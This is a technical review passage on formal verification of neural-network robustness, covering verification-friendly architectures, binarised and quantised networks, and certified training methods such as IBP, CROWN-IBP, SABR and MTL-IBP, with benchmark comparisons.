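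Wider networks were also harder to verify. On photographs, widening four-layer networks from 100 to 500 neurons per layer reduced the number of proofs from 82 to 39 with GeLU activations and from 60 to 22 with sine activations. Even these comparisons are rough, because each network had its own selection of difficult images. They also don't hold the total number of neurons fixed. The 2018 advice may have been right for Reluplex, but there is little reason to apply it to verifiers that depend on propagated bounds.

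### A family of small networks

The ACAS Xu developers used a separate network for each combination of previous advice and time to loss of vertical separation. Kuper and colleagues suggested doing the same elsewhere by making some inputs discrete and training one small network for each combination of their values. This could greatly reduce the worst-case number of cases, which grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons in a network but only linearly with the number of networks. If ten networks with 12 unstable neurons each could replace one with 60, the worst case would fall from about 10^18 cases to about 41,000. The proofs are also independent, so they can run on separate machines.

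But the number of networks multiplies with every input made discrete. A third such input with nine values would have turned the 45 ACAS Xu networks into 405. The idea is useless for an image classifier with thousands of pixels. The guarantee also has a gap, because time to loss of vertical separation is continuous but the networks cover only nine values of it. The system has to choose one of nine networks for every value in between, and the advice may jump when it switches. Separate proofs about two neighbouring networks do not show that they agree at the switch.

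Later verifiers can get part of the benefit without redesigning the network by splitting the input box. They must still check the full network on each piece, though many neurons may become stable, whereas a family can use smaller networks from the start. Kuper and colleagues did not compare the ACAS Xu family with a single network of equal accuracy, so the size of the gain is unknown. The proposal makes sense for controllers with few inputs, especially if some are naturally discrete.

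### Smooth activation functions

In 2018, the most successful verifiers handled only piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU and max-pooling, and attempts to verify sigmoid networks had scaled far less well. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid are harder because splitting their input range doesn't make them linear. For example, when x is between 0 and 2, x² lies between the lines 2x − 1 and 2x, which are 1 apart. If a verifier splits the range at x = 1 and draws new lines on each side, the gap shrinks to ¼. Each further halving of the range divides the gap by four again, but it never reaches zero. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so a single split there removes the gap.

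GenBaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, extends branch and bound to such functions. It has to choose both which neuron to split and where to split it. For each function and range, it looks for the split point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. It does this once per network and stores the results in a lookup table. Building the table took from 49 seconds for sigmoid to about 13 minutes for an LSTM (a network with internal memory).

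To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates how much each possible split would improve the final bound. The initial CROWN pass has already produced a linear bound on each neuron in terms of the network's inputs. GenBaB updates only the relaxation directly after the neuron, then substitutes the stored bound instead of propagating back through the earlier layers. The older rule, BaBSR, saves time by dropping the linear terms.

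Shi and colleagues tested these choices on photograph classifiers with four layers of 100 neurons. For each network, they kept 100 images whose robustness plain CROWN could not prove and an attack could not disprove. They used a radius of 1/255 and a time limit of five minutes.

| Activation | Proofs without splitting | Midpoint splits, BaBSR rule | Midpoint splits, new rule | Optimised splits, new rule |
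|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GeLU | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |

For three of the four functions, choosing the right neuron brought most of the gain. The split point mattered noticeably only for sine and GeLU.

GenBaB also handles products, quotients and other operations with several inputs. In one benchmark, a network produces an operating plan for power plants, and the verifier checks the plan against nonlinear physical constraints. GenBaB proved all 22 properties that an attack had not refuted, compared with 16 without splitting. Splitting only the ReLUs, with the new rule, was enough to prove 21. On four small vision transformers, splitting the other functions as well also added only one or two proofs per network. Much of the gain on networks that mix ReLUs with other nonlinear functions therefore came from splitting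 the ReLUs.

A method based on Marabou reported proofs for 96 of 100 images on the nine-layer sigmoid network mentioned above. At least four of these proofs must be wrong, because an attack had found counterexamples for 8 of the images.

GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition according to Ladner and colleagues. Networks with smooth activation functions can therefore now be verified, and there is much less reason to avoid them. ReLUs still have the advantage that each neuron needs to be split at most once. It is hard to tell from these results how much this helps in practice, because the selected images differ from network to network.

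### Binarised networks as logical formulas

The last proposal was to lower number precision by using quantised networks, which store their weights and neuron outputs as integers of a few bits. Kuper and colleagues expected these networks to be easier to verify because they are simple and small. They cited early research on the extreme case, binarised networks, in which each neuron outputs a single bit and each weight is −1 or 1.

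A binarised neuron counts how many of its inputs match the signs of their weights, and outputs true if the count reaches a threshold. For example, a neuron with true/false inputs a, b and c, weights 1, −1 and 1, and a threshold of two outputs true exactly when at least two of "a", "not b" and "c" hold. Other constants in the layer, such as biases, only move the threshold. The neuron is therefore equivalent to a logical formula (six short clauses are enough here), and so is the whole network. The verifier adds the input set and the negated property to this formula, and a SAT solver looks for a counterexample. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues published the first exact encoding of this kind in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017). For a digit classifier with five fully connected layers, they could prove robustness or find a counterexample for up to 95% of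 the images.

The formulas grow quickly, though. The standard encoding of a neuron adds variables to keep a running count, roughly one for each pair of an input and a possible count up to the threshold, so a neuron with 784 inputs and a threshold of 392 needs about 300,000. *In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) traced part of the problem to density. Because every weight is −1 or 1, each neuron depends on every neuron in the previous layer.

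They also found that the solver can deduce little from the formulas. Suppose a neuron outputs true exactly when at least two of "not a", "not b" and "c" hold, and the solver has set a to true. If the output were also set to true, the solver could deduce that b is false and c is true. But the output usually isn't set yet, so the solver has to keep trying values and finds contradictions late. Narodytska and colleagues changed the training so that small weights become zero and drop out of the formula. With this and other changes, they reported gains of more than 10 to 20 times without losing accuracy.

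Jia and Rinard worked on the solver and the network together. Their solver, MiniSatCS, keeps each neuron as a single counting constraint instead of translating it into clauses. It counts the inputs already fixed as true or false and sets the output once those counts determine it. If the output is already fixed, it can sometimes set the remaining inputs. This made verification more than a hundred times as fast as with an unmodified SAT solver. MiniSatCS follows the 2018 idea of building a domain-specific constraint into the solver, but the constraint handles counting instead of ReLUs.

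On the network side, besides BinMask, they added a training penalty on high thresholds. The solver can fix a neuron's output early if the neuron needs only a few true inputs to reach its threshold. On a larger photograph classifier with a radius of 8/255, the weakest penalty cut the mean solving time from 206 seconds to 0.01, but it also cut test accuracy from 54% to 41%. On digits, accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points.

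Jia and Rinard compared the finished system with exact verification of real-valued networks of the same architecture from the 2018 MIT experiments, which were trained to be easy to verify. The figures below are for the smaller architecture.

| Task and radius | Certified accuracy, binarised / real-valued | Test accuracy, binarised / real-valued | Mean time, binarised / real-valued |
|---|---|---|---|
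| Digits, 0.1 | 89% / 94% | 97% / 99% | 0.016 s / 5.5 s |
| Digits, 0.3 | 66% / 81% | 94% / 97% | 0.015 s / 7.1 s |
| Photographs, 2/255 | 26% / 46% | 47% / 61% | 0.027 s / 66 s |
| Photographs, 8/255 | 19% / 20% | 38% / 40% | 0.033 s / 61 s |

Jia and Rinard call the certified accuracy comparable in most cases, which is generous given the 20-point gap in the third row. The binarised networks had higher certified accuracy in two comparisons on the larger architecture, where the real-valued verifier often ran out of time. On digits at radius 0.3, for example, it was 78% for the binarised network and 60% for the real-valued one. The real-valued times come from an earlier paper and a mixed-integer solver, so they do not show how the binarised networks' times compare with those of today's GPU verifiers.

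*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a solver that also keeps the counting constraints whole, and that writes a proof that a separate, formally verified program can check. It solved all 125 true robustness properties, and the checker confirmed 124 of the proofs. A leading SAT solver working on clauses solved 77. A solver for linear constraints over true/false variables solved 123, but its checker could confirm only 67 in time. During development, proof checking also exposed a bug in the new solver that ordinary testing had not easily revealed.

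The same tools can estimate how many inputs in a set violate the property, which most verifiers for other networks cannot do. The program adds random constraints, each ruling out about half of the violating inputs. If n remain after m constraints, the estimate is n·2^m. Yang and colleagues obtained checked estimates for 827 of 960 problems, compared with 41 for the clause-based version. These networks are still small, however, as clause-based methods had reached hundreds of neurons and solvers with built-in counting had reached thousands.

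### Why rounding makes the problem harder

With more than one bit per number, the approach through pure logic becomes much less convenient, and methods for real-valued networks do not apply directly. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, describe a typical quantised neuron in three steps:

1. Compute the weighted sum of the integer inputs and add the bias.
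2. Divide by a power of two and round to an integer.
3. Replace negative results with 0 and results above a fixed maximum with that maximum.

A quantized neuron's output is a step function of its weighted sum. A ReLU has two linear pieces, but an 8-bit neuron can have 256 flat steps, so a verifier that treats each step as a case may have to check up to 256 cases per neuron. Linear programming works well with a few long linear pieces but badly with many short ones.

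Verification has to account for rounding, because a property that holds in exact arithmetic can fail on real hardware. In the small example network from earlier sections, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) never exceeds 2, so the property y ≤ 2.5 holds. Now suppose the hardware rounds each hidden neuron's output to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, the outputs 1.5 and 0.5 become 2 and 1, so y = 3 and the property fails. Real formats are finer, but errors add up over many neurons and layers. *Learning Verifiable Representations* (Lechner, 2022) shows that robustness does not change monotonically with the number of bits, so a developer cannot prove it at one precision and assume it at higher ones.

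Henzinger and colleagues translated the exact integer arithmetic into a formula about bit vectors and gave it to an SMT solver. They simplified the formula by using interval arithmetic to remove cases of an activation function that could never occur, giving each variable only as many bits as its range required, and reusing multiplications (6x is 3x shifted by one binary digit). They tested the method on a 6-bit digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, using radii measured in whole steps of pixel brightness.

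| Radius | Earlier encoding | Improved encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% solved | 100% solved |
| 2 | 20% | 95% |
| 3 | 2% | 74% |
| 4 | 1% | 56% |

Leaving out the removal of impossible cases cut the share of problems solved over all radii from 81% to 23%. Leaving out either of the other two simplifications made almost no difference. As with real-valued networks, most of the gain came from determining in advance which cases a neuron can be in. Even so, a network with 96 hidden neurons was already difficult at radius 4, although mixed-integer programming had handled 100,000 real-valued ReLUs long before.

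### What the PSPACE result covers

Henzinger and colleagues thought this lag was partly unavoidable, because they had proved that exact verification of quantised networks against bit-level specifications is PSPACE-hard. Their proof starts from a standard PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether logical statements such as "for every a there is a b that differs from a" are true. A statement with k "for every" variables has 2^k combinations to check, so the proof uses 2^k-bit numbers, with one bit for each combination.

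In the example k is 1, so the numbers have two bits. The variable a becomes the constant 01, meaning that a is false in the first case and true in the second. The network's input supplies b. A bitwise comparison of a and b checks both cases at once, and b = 10 passes because it differs from 01 in both positions, so the statement is true. As k grows, the numbers become exponentially longer, but the problem description stays short because writing the bit width 2^k takes only about k binary digits.

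No deployed network has numbers like that. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, separated the possible versions of the problem:

| What the verifier receives | Linear specification | Bit-level specification |
|---|---|---|
| A network that is already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights and a separate fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
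| Exact weights and a separate floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, exact class unknown |

If the network is already quantised, the problem is in NP because a proposed counterexample is short and easy to check by running the network on it and testing the output. A counterexample can be exponentially longer than the problem description only when the verifier receives the number format separately, with its width written as a compact number.

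Henzinger and colleagues attributed the extra difficulty to the quantised networks, and Alsmann and colleagues to the richer specification language. Going by the table, neither is enough alone, because the complexity rises only when a bit-level specification is combined with a separately given format.

Local robustness of a 6-bit or 8-bit network needs only linear specifications, so its worst-case complexity class is the same as for a real-valued network, and low precision does not make the problem easier in theory. The PSPACE result also doesn't explain why the verifiers are slow. The staircase and the lack of good relaxations for it are more likely causes. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible without asymptotic overhead, but NP-complete problems can still differ greatly in practical difficulty.

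### Do amenable designs come free?

Kuper and colleagues hoped that developers would choose verification-friendly designs anyway, to gain speed or save memory or power. For this to work, the designs that engineers want must have the properties that make verification easier, not just share a name with designs that do.

Pruning to save storage differs from pruning to speed up verification. To save storage, an engineer removes weights where most of them are, often in a large fully connected layer. One such layer largely determined the overall share of zeros in Jia and Rinard's small networks, but sparsity in the convolutional layers made the solver fast. They note that pruning real-valued networks also tends to leave the convolutional layers denser.

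The mismatch is worse for precision. Engineers commonly use 8 bits. Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, for example, was designed for 8-bit networks, according to Henzinger and colleagues. SAT solvers do best with one bit, but Henzinger and colleagues describe one-bit networks as not very common in practice. A proof about the original network does not apply to its 8-bit version, so quantising for efficiency can turn a problem that verifiers handle well into one they handle badly. Besides speed, binarised networks have the advantage that their arithmetic can be exact, so a proof can cover the program that actually runs.

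ACAS Xu remains the best example of a design that helped verification by accident. Elsewhere, large gains have usually required changes made specifically to make verification easier, such as Jia and Rinard's penalty on thresholds. On photographs, the weakest penalty lowered ordinary accuracy by 13 percentage points but raised accuracy under attack from 15% to 27%. A developer who needs robustness might accept that trade, but one who only wants a faster or smaller network has no reason to accept it.

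## Training networks so that their robustness can be proved

The 2018 proposals concerned a network's architecture, but the training objective gives more direct control over how many neurons are unstable. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) reported the first direct test of designing training and verification together.

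### Training for stable neurons

Xiao and colleagues at MIT started from adversarial training, the standard way to make a classifier resist attacks. At each training step, an attack searches the box around each image for the change that misleads the network most, and the network learns from the altered images. The trained network usually resists attacks well, but verifiers can rarely prove that it does. The group added one change at a time to a digit classifier, using boxes of radius 0.1, and ran the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues on each version.

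| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Unstable ReLUs per image | Mean solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| ℓ1 regularisation | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 22.0 s |
| Setting weights below 0.001 to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 11.7 s |
| Removing rarely needed ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| Stability loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.49 s |

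The first row covers only the first 100 test images because each took so long to verify. The verifier had up to an hour per image. The other rows cover all 10,000 images, with a limit of two minutes each. With only 100 images, the 19% could easily be off by eight percentage points, but the jump to 82% is far too large to be chance. The longer time limit also favoured the first row.

Xiao and colleagues credited the first two improvements to sparse weights, which leave fewer variables in the solver's linear programs. But the ℓ1 penalty also removed two thirds of the unstable neurons, so its effect could come from either the sparser weights or the smaller number of unstable neurons. In the next row, zeroing the smallest weights nearly halved the solving time while leaving the number of unstable neurons almost unchanged, so sparsity itself helps this kind of solver.

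For the fourth row, they set to zero any neuron that was active on fewer than 10% of the training images. If a neuron was inactive on fewer than 10% of the images, they removed its ReLU and let the input pass through unchanged.

The last row adds a term to the training loss (the number that training tries to make small). For a neuron whose input lies between l and u, the term is

−tanh(1 + u·l)

If l and u have the same sign, their product is positive and the term is close to −1. If they have opposite signs and are not tiny, the term rises towards +1. In the running example, each neuron's input lies between −2 and 2, so the term is 0.995. In the shifted version, the inputs lie between 0 and 4, and the term is −0.76. The product of the signs of u and l would mark unstable neurons more exactly, but it is flat almost everywhere, so it provides no useful gradient for adjusting the weights. The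 smooth version can miss unstable neurons with narrow ranges. For a neuron with a range from −0.1 to 0.1, the term is also about −0.76.

The bounds l and u come from interval arithmetic, or from a tighter variant that cancels terms across neurons known to be active. Both overestimate the number of unstable neurons, so the loss penalises every unstable neuron and some stable ones.

Stability training made solving 13 times as fast at a radius of 0.1, 8 times at 0.2 and 4 times at 0.3, while test accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The paper's headline speedup of 4–13x comes from these figures, which exclude the 4 to 10 seconds per image that the verifier needs to compute bounds and set up each problem. With that time included, the total fell from about 16 or 17 seconds per image to between 5 and 7, a speedup of two to three times. However, the comparison network already had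 its rarely needed ReLUs removed, so the figures understate the total contribution of stability. A stronger stability penalty cut the number of unstable neurons by 84% and made solving 65 times as fast, but lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

The results were less favourable on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At a radius of 8/255, the stability loss raised the share of images proved robust from 7% to 20%, but test accuracy dropped from 51% to 40%. The true share of robust images was between 7% (proved) and 31% (not broken by an attack) without the stability loss, and between 20% and 23% with it. The stability loss nearly closed the gap between the true share and the proved share, but it may have done so partly by making the network less robust.

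### Training on interval bounds

Xiao and colleagues wanted to train networks that would be easier to verify with any exact verifier. Other groups at the time trained networks on the same bound they later used for the proof, which can make a network's robustness hard to prove with other methods. Xiao and colleagues cite two such methods that each proved robustness for fewer than 10% of the images when applied to a network trained for the other.

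The cheapest bound turned out to be the most useful one. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, trained on interval arithmetic, which they call interval bound propagation, or IBP. It describes the possible inputs of a layer by the centre μ and the half-width r of a box. A layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

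μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then acts separately on the two ends of each interval, μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. At the output, the method assembles the worst case: the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. The training loss is

L = κ·ℓ(ordinary scores) + (1 − κ)·ℓ(worst-case scores)

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is small when the correct class scores much higher than the others. If the correct class still ranks first with the worst-case scores, interval arithmetic has proved the image robust, so lowering the second term produces more proofs.

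Gowal and colleagues tighten the bounds by merging the last layer with the comparison between classes, which lets them bound the difference between two scores directly. Suppose the correct class scores h + 1 and another class scores h, with h between 0 and 2. The correct class always wins by 1, but separate bounds on the two scores give at least 1 for the correct class and at most 2 for the other, so it appears that the correct class could lose. Merging the last layer helped small networks a little and large ones hardly at all.

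Training with interval bounds is fast because it needs only about two extra passes through the network. On a small digit classifier, one round through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with interval bounds and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training. Another method with tighter bounds took two minutes.

Interval training fails if it starts at the full radius, because the intervals in a large untrained network are very wide. Gowal and colleagues therefore increase the radius ε gradually. For digits, the first 2,000 steps use only the ordinary loss. Over the next 10,000 steps, ε grows from zero to its target while κ falls from 1 to either 0.5 or 0, and both stay fixed for the remaining 48,000 steps. Photographs need a slower ramp, which takes 50,000 of the 100,000 steps. Without the gradual increase in ε, no network exceeded 11.35% accuracy on digits at a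 radius of 0.4, which is about what a network would score by always giving the same answer.

Interval bounds are nearly exact on networks trained this way. Gowal and colleagues compared the certified accuracy from intervals alone with the certified accuracy from a mixed-integer solver given ten minutes per image.

| Task and radius | Intervals alone | Mixed-integer solver |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 97.1% | 97.8% |
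| Digits, 0.3 | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.1% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.6% | 32.0% |

At the larger radii, the solver raised certified accuracy by half a percentage point or less. These certified accuracies were well above those of Xiao and colleagues, who had reached 81% on digits at a radius of 0.3 and 20% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Part of the improvement came from using larger networks. The bounds took little computation, which made it practical to train networks with up to 230,000 hidden neurons.

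Gowal and colleagues went further, training a network with 1.8 million hidden neurons to sort downscaled ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Its certified accuracy at a radius of 1/255 was only 6.1%, and its ordinary accuracy was 16%, compared with 51% after normal training. Random guessing would get 0.1%. The exact verifiers of the time could handle about 100,000 ReLUs, so training had made it possible to verify much larger networks than solvers could alone, although robustness was proved for only a small share of images.

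### Between the attack and the bound

Later methods kept interval propagation but tried to reduce how much accuracy it loses. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interval propagation as the core of all recent leading methods. The main successors differ in the loss they use instead of the pure interval loss.

CROWN-IBP bounds the hidden neurons with intervals and then uses CROWN's back-substitution once, for the output. This gives tighter output bounds without a full CROWN calculation for every hidden layer. During the ramp-up, a coefficient β shifts the loss gradually from these bounds to plain interval bounds.

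SABR first uses an attack to find a damaging input, then computes interval bounds over only a small box near it, τ times as wide as the full box. The resulting loss is unsound because the small box may miss the true worst case. This doesn't weaken the final guarantee, since a sound verifier checks the finished network over the full box.

MTL-IBP mixes the loss under attack with the loss from the interval bounds:

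L = α·L(intervals) + (1 − α)·L(attack)

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives pure interval training. The true worst-case loss always lies between the two losses, because the attack gives a lower bound on it and the intervals give an upper bound. For any one image, some unknown value of α gives exactly the true loss.

The running example shows how far apart these losses can be. Let the correct class always score 2.5 and the other class score y, so the property y ≤ 2.5 means the correct class wins. For two classes, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(y − 2.5)). Suppose the attack finds x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where y reaches its true maximum of 2.

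| Method | Worst-case value of y | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alone | 2 | 0.47 |
| SABR with τ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| MTL-IBP with α = 0.1 | a mixture of the losses at 2 and 4 | 0.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 3 | 0.97 |
| Intervals | 4 | 1.70 |

For SABR, the small box runs from 0.8 to 1 in x1 and from −0.1 to 0.1 in x2. The interval bound on this box is 2.2, and for a general τ it is 2 + 2τ.

The attack is exact here, so α = 0 would give the true loss. But training on that loss alone would not tighten the bounds, and a verifier might then need a long search to prove a property that holds. A large α tightens the bounds, which makes more images provable and the proofs quicker, but keeping the intervals narrow lowers the network's ordinary accuracy.

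In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) list the certified accuracy of the original MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, it is 51.4% with a fast incomplete verifier and 63.2% with a complete one. At 8/255, the two figures are 34.6% and 35.4%. Many of the certificates at the smaller radius therefore depend on branch and bound. Networks of this general kind are now hard enough to verify that they can test solvers. Ladner and colleagues list a 2026 competition benchmark called "challenging certified training".

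### The paradox of certified training

Tighter bounds give better results in verification, but usually not in training. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same digit classifier with five relaxations at a radius of 0.3. They measured each relaxation's tightness on a separate, normally trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

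| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (linear expressions, but intervals at unstable ReLUs) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP without the shift to intervals | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (parallel lines above and below each unstable ReLU) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The loosest relaxation gave the best network by a wide margin. The order isn't perfectly reversed, since CROWN slightly beat the looser DeepZ.

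Training with hBox must have done worse than training with intervals because the optimisation stopped at worse weights. hBox is provably tighter than intervals on every network, so it can prove robustness for every image that intervals can. The best network that interval training could produce would therefore have at least as high a certified accuracy under hBox. If training always found the best weights, hBox would do at least as well as intervals.

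Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the loss. The first is continuity. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) uses a single neuron to show how continuity can fail. The neuron is y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is the number to learn. CROWN's rule of thumb bounds the ReLU from below with a line of slope 1 if the ReLU's input range reaches further above zero than below it, and slope 0 otherwise. For w at or below 0, the slope is 0 and the lower bound on y is 1. For w just above 0, the slope is 1 and the lower bound is w, so the bound drops abruptly from 1 to almost 0 as w rises past 0.

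Training to minimize this bound moves w down towards 0 and then past it. The bound then jumps back up to 1 and is flat there, so the gradient is zero and cannot move w back. The interval bound has no such jump. For every w up to 1, it equals 1, which is also the exact minimum of y.

The second property is sensitivity, meaning how irregularly the loss responds to small changes in the weights. A sensitive loss tends to have many local minima, where training can get stuck even though much better weights exist elsewhere. Intervals give a continuous loss with low sensitivity, while the tighter relaxations in the table give losses that are discontinuous, highly sensitive, or both. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair existing relaxations, but improving one property often made another worse.

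Their evidence is mostly a correlation across a handful of relaxations. Balauca and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by keeping the relaxation and changing only the shape of the loss. They replaced the loss at each set of weights with its average over small random changes to those weights. They proved that the averaged loss is continuous and differentiable, and that its local minima are shallower. The size of the random changes matters. In one test, a standard deviation of 0.000001 left the bad minimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 flattened the loss so much that the useful minimum vanished too.

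| Relaxation | Ordinary gradients | Smoothing without gradients | Smoothing with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 91.2% | 87.0% | 90.5% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.8% | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| CROWN | 90.0% | 91.5% | 91.9% |

The figures are certified accuracies. With smoothing, they rise as the bounds get tighter, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that the shape of the loss causes the paradox. But smoothing improves the networks only slightly, as the best smoothed result is just 0.7 percentage points above plain interval training. The version without gradients is also slow, and the one with gradients runs up to 40 times as fast.

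Because of the paradox, progress on solvers carries over only partly to training. A tighter relaxation immediately makes a better verifier, but not necessarily a better training method.

### Keeping weights to one sign

Interval arithmetic loses information when a network mixes positive and negative weights. Lin, Ivanov and colleagues, in *T4V*, give an example with two inputs, each between −0.01 and 0.01. The first layer computes a = x1 + x2 and b = 3·x1 + 3·x2, and the second computes 5a − 3b. This simplifies to −4·x1 − 4·x2, which lies between −0.08 and 0.08. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that a and b rise together, so it gives a range from −0.28 to 0.28, which is 3.5 times as wide.

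If the weights within each layer all have the same sign, no such cancellation can occur. Lin and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic is then exact for a stack of linear layers of any depth. Strictly enforcing this condition would make a network unsuitable for most tasks, because a ReLU network with no negative weights can never lower a score when an input rises. They therefore made the constraint soft, penalizing negative weights nine times as heavily as positive ones.

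The experiments used three digit classifiers and one CIFAR-10 classifier. As the weight of the penalty grew, the verifier finished in time on a much larger share of images, up to 90% for the two-layer digit networks. Small penalties clearly increased this share with little loss of accuracy, but large ones reduced accuracy severely. For the five-layer network, the useful range of penalties was narrow, and results varied a lot between training runs when the penalty was combined with interval training.

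The theorem probably doesn't explain these gains. It covers single scores, but robustness depends on the difference between two scores, which reintroduces negative weights at the last step. The verifier, Xu and colleagues' bound propagation program, uses linear expressions and already makes no error on linear layers. Lin and colleagues also compared their networks only with ones that had no weight penalty. An ℓ1 penalty, which treats both signs alike, had a large effect in the MIT experiments, so a penalty of that kind might have produced much of the same gain. Their measure counts counterexamples as well as proofs, so it reflects how quickly the verifier finishes, and robustness has to be assessed with a separate attack.

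Another option is to limit how much the output can change when the input changes, either with a penalty on the weights or, as in Lipschitz-bounded networks, through the architecture.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

Certified training lowers accuracy very little on digits. Gowal and colleagues' normally trained digit classifier was right on 99.4% of test images, and their interval-trained network for radius 0.4 was right on 98.3%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 83% with normal training, 70% with interval training at radius 2/255, and 49% at 8/255. The error rate at the larger radius was about three times as high as with normal training.

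Some of this loss of ordinary accuracy may come from making the network robust rather than from making its robustness provable. Adversarial training at 8/255 kept ordinary accuracy at 80%, which suggests that the loss comes mainly from provability. But the comparison is uneven, because that network was right on only 24% of images under attack, compared with 35% for the interval-trained one.

Requiring narrow intervals restricts what a network can learn. Gowal and colleagues found that nearly all the weights in the first layers of their trained networks were close to zero, and concluded that interval training strongly limits a network's capacity. In principle the restriction could be mild. Jovanović and colleagues cite a theorem that networks with provably tight interval bounds can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The theorem guarantees that such networks exist, but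 the networks that current training methods produce fall far short of them.

### How much of the progress was tuning?

All these methods have many settings, including the learning rate, the length of each phase, the training radius and the coefficients κ, β, τ and α. Until recently, researchers mostly chose these settings by hand and reported one network per task. In 2025, Mao, Balauca and Vechev presented CTBench, a benchmark for which they implemented the main methods consistently and tuned each with a grid search. This tuning raised the certified accuracy of several older methods but often lowered their ordinary accuracy.

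Kaulen and colleagues argued that comparing one network per method cannot show which method is better, because one may have higher ordinary accuracy and the other higher certified accuracy. So they searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of results that no other result beats on one measure without losing on the other. They ran 300 training trials for each method and task, using an automatic search to choose the settings, and checked the best networks with α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives ordinary accuracy first and certified accuracy second. For the new results, it shows the network that Kaulen and colleagues compared with CTBench's. Tiny ImageNet consists of somewhat larger photographs in 200 classes.

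| Task and method | Earlier publication | CTBench | Re-tuned in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, 2/255** | | | |
| Intervals | 66.8 / 52.9 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 69.2 / 56.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.5 / 54.0 | 67.6 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 |
| SABR | 79.2 / 62.8 | 77.9 / 63.6 | 80.2 / 64.4 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.1 / 63.2 | 78.8 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
| **CIFAR-10, 8/255** | | | |
| Intervals | 48.9 / 35.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
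| CROWN-IBP | 46.3 / 33.4 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 52.5 / 34.4 |
| SABR | 52.4 / 35.1 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 56.1 / 34.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 53.4 / 35.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 |
| **Tiny ImageNet, 1/255** | | | |
| Intervals | 25.9 / 17.9 | 26.8 / 19.8 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | 25.6 / 17.9 | 28.4 / 22.1 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | 28.9 / 20.5 | 30.6 / 21.0 | 42.1 / 27.4 |
| MTL-IBP | 37.6 / 26.1 | 36.0 / 27.7 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

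How much of the progress since plain interval training is real depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, most of it is. MTL-IBP's published lead over interval training was 10 percentage points of certified accuracy, and about 8.5 remain after tuning both methods. But its lead over CROWN-IBP shrank from 9 points to less than 4, so more than half of that lead came from poor settings for CROWN-IBP. Later researchers had dropped CROWN-IBP's gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss, which Kaulen and colleagues found was crucial.

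At 8/255, certified accuracy has improved little. All four methods reach 34% to 35%, and Gowal and colleagues had already reached 32% in 2018, though the newer methods keep a few more points of ordinary accuracy. Certified accuracy has also stagnated on digits at a radius of 0.3, where well-tuned interval training reaches 94.0% and MTL-IBP reaches 93.7%.

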